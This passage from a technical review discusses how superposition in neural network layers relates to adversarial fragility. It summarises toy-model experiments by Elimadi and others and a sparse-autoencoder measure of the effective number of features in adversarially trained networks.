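Stevinson and colleagues read this table as evidence that reduced capacity isn't the only cause of fragility, because accuracy on blurred and noisy images did rise with the width of the layer. The table also limits their own explanation. In the widest network, which had ten dimensions, the overlap between class vectors averaged 0.12 in size. Ten evenly spaced vectors, the counterpart of the 120° arrangement, overlap by −0.11, which is harmless for ranking. The network's last layer was therefore probably close to safe, yet the network still failed on about 85% of the images it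 had classified correctly. The cause must lie mostly in earlier layers. Superposition there could be responsible, but the features in those layers have no labels, and the experiments didn't measure it.

Linear classifiers are a clearer example of vulnerability without superposition. The ones that researchers attacked in 2013 and 2014 were easy to fool, and a linear classifier for two classes computes only one weighted sum, so there is no second feature for it to overlap with. Stevinson and colleagues define superposition as storage from which the features can be approximately recovered, so combining the 784 pixels of a digit into one score doesn't count, because nobody can recover the digit from the score. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Since the arrangement at 120° is safe, superposition seems to be sufficient only if the overlaps affect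 the answer.

### What adversarial training drops

Adversarial training reduced superposition in Gorton and Lewis's toy models, but they did not establish why. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposed that this training discards non-robust features, patterns that help on clean inputs but that a small change can reverse. The layer would then have fewer features to store, so they would overlap less.

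Elimadi used the same toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions and first confirmed that adversarially trained models dropped more features than ordinary ones. To find out which, he multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2, then counted the 30 stronger features as robust and the 70 weaker ones as non-robust. At each of the four sparsity levels he tested, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. At the two highest levels, 88% and 90%, the ordinary model dropped none.

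The experiment's design made this perfect match likely. The attack could change an input by 10% of the average input norm. At 90% sparsity, this was about 0.9, while a weak feature was at most 0.2 and an active strong feature was at least 5.4. The attack could therefore change any weak feature by several times its maximum value. Under those conditions, storing the weak features brought little benefit and added ways to cause errors.

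Non-robust features interested Ilyas and colleagues because they help to predict a label. The experiment also leaves this out, since the toy model has no labels and only reproduces its input. Elimadi acknowledges that his version of the distinction is an approximation. Still, the result plausibly connects the two explanations. Fragile patterns in the data take up room in a layer and crowd the other features, so discarding them could also remove the crowding.

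Elimadi also reports that the dropped features overlapped more with the others than the retained ones did. This is harder to interpret, because he counts a feature as dropped when its vector is shorter than 0.01, and he rescaled the vectors before measuring overlap. The direction of a vector that training has shrunk almost to nothing may mean little.

### Counting features in real networks

If adversarial training works by reducing superposition, robust networks should generally represent fewer features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that whether robust networks do so depends on the task and the size of the network.

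They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted features by how evenly the activity is shared among them. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activation over many inputs, the effective number of features is

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i\log p_i}.$$

Four features with equal shares give $F = 4$. If one has 97% of the activity and the other three have 1% each, $F$ is only 1.18. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition. A value above 1 means the layer holds more features than it could store without interference. In toy models with known features, the measure correlated at 0.94 with the true amount of superposition.

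Bereska and colleagues adversarially trained networks of several designs on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On tasks with two classes, the effective number of features rose, in some cases doubling. With ten classes it tended to fall, by up to 60%. Networks with more capacity were more likely to gain features. Among networks with one hidden layer, those with 8 neurons lost features on every task, and those with 512 gained features even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features and the later ones gained many. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks with spare capacity add features that serve as a defence, while those short of capacity have to drop features.

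These results contradict the idea that robustness always requires less superposition, but they may be compatible with the ResNet-18 results of Gorton and Lewis, whose networks had to distinguish the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. That is a much harder task for a network of that size, so one would expect it to lose features.

They also don't rule out that interference causes fragility, because $F$ measures how evenly a layer spreads its activity, not how much its feature vectors overlap. A layer of 512 neurons can go from 100 effective features to 200 and still have a separate dimension for each. Even when features outnumber neurons, the same number of features can be arranged in a safe or a fragile way, as the two arrangements of three classes show.

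The count also depends on the autoencoder. When the penalty on activity was too weak, larger autoencoders split features into finer ones and the count kept growing. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks only under identical settings and treating the absolute numbers with caution.
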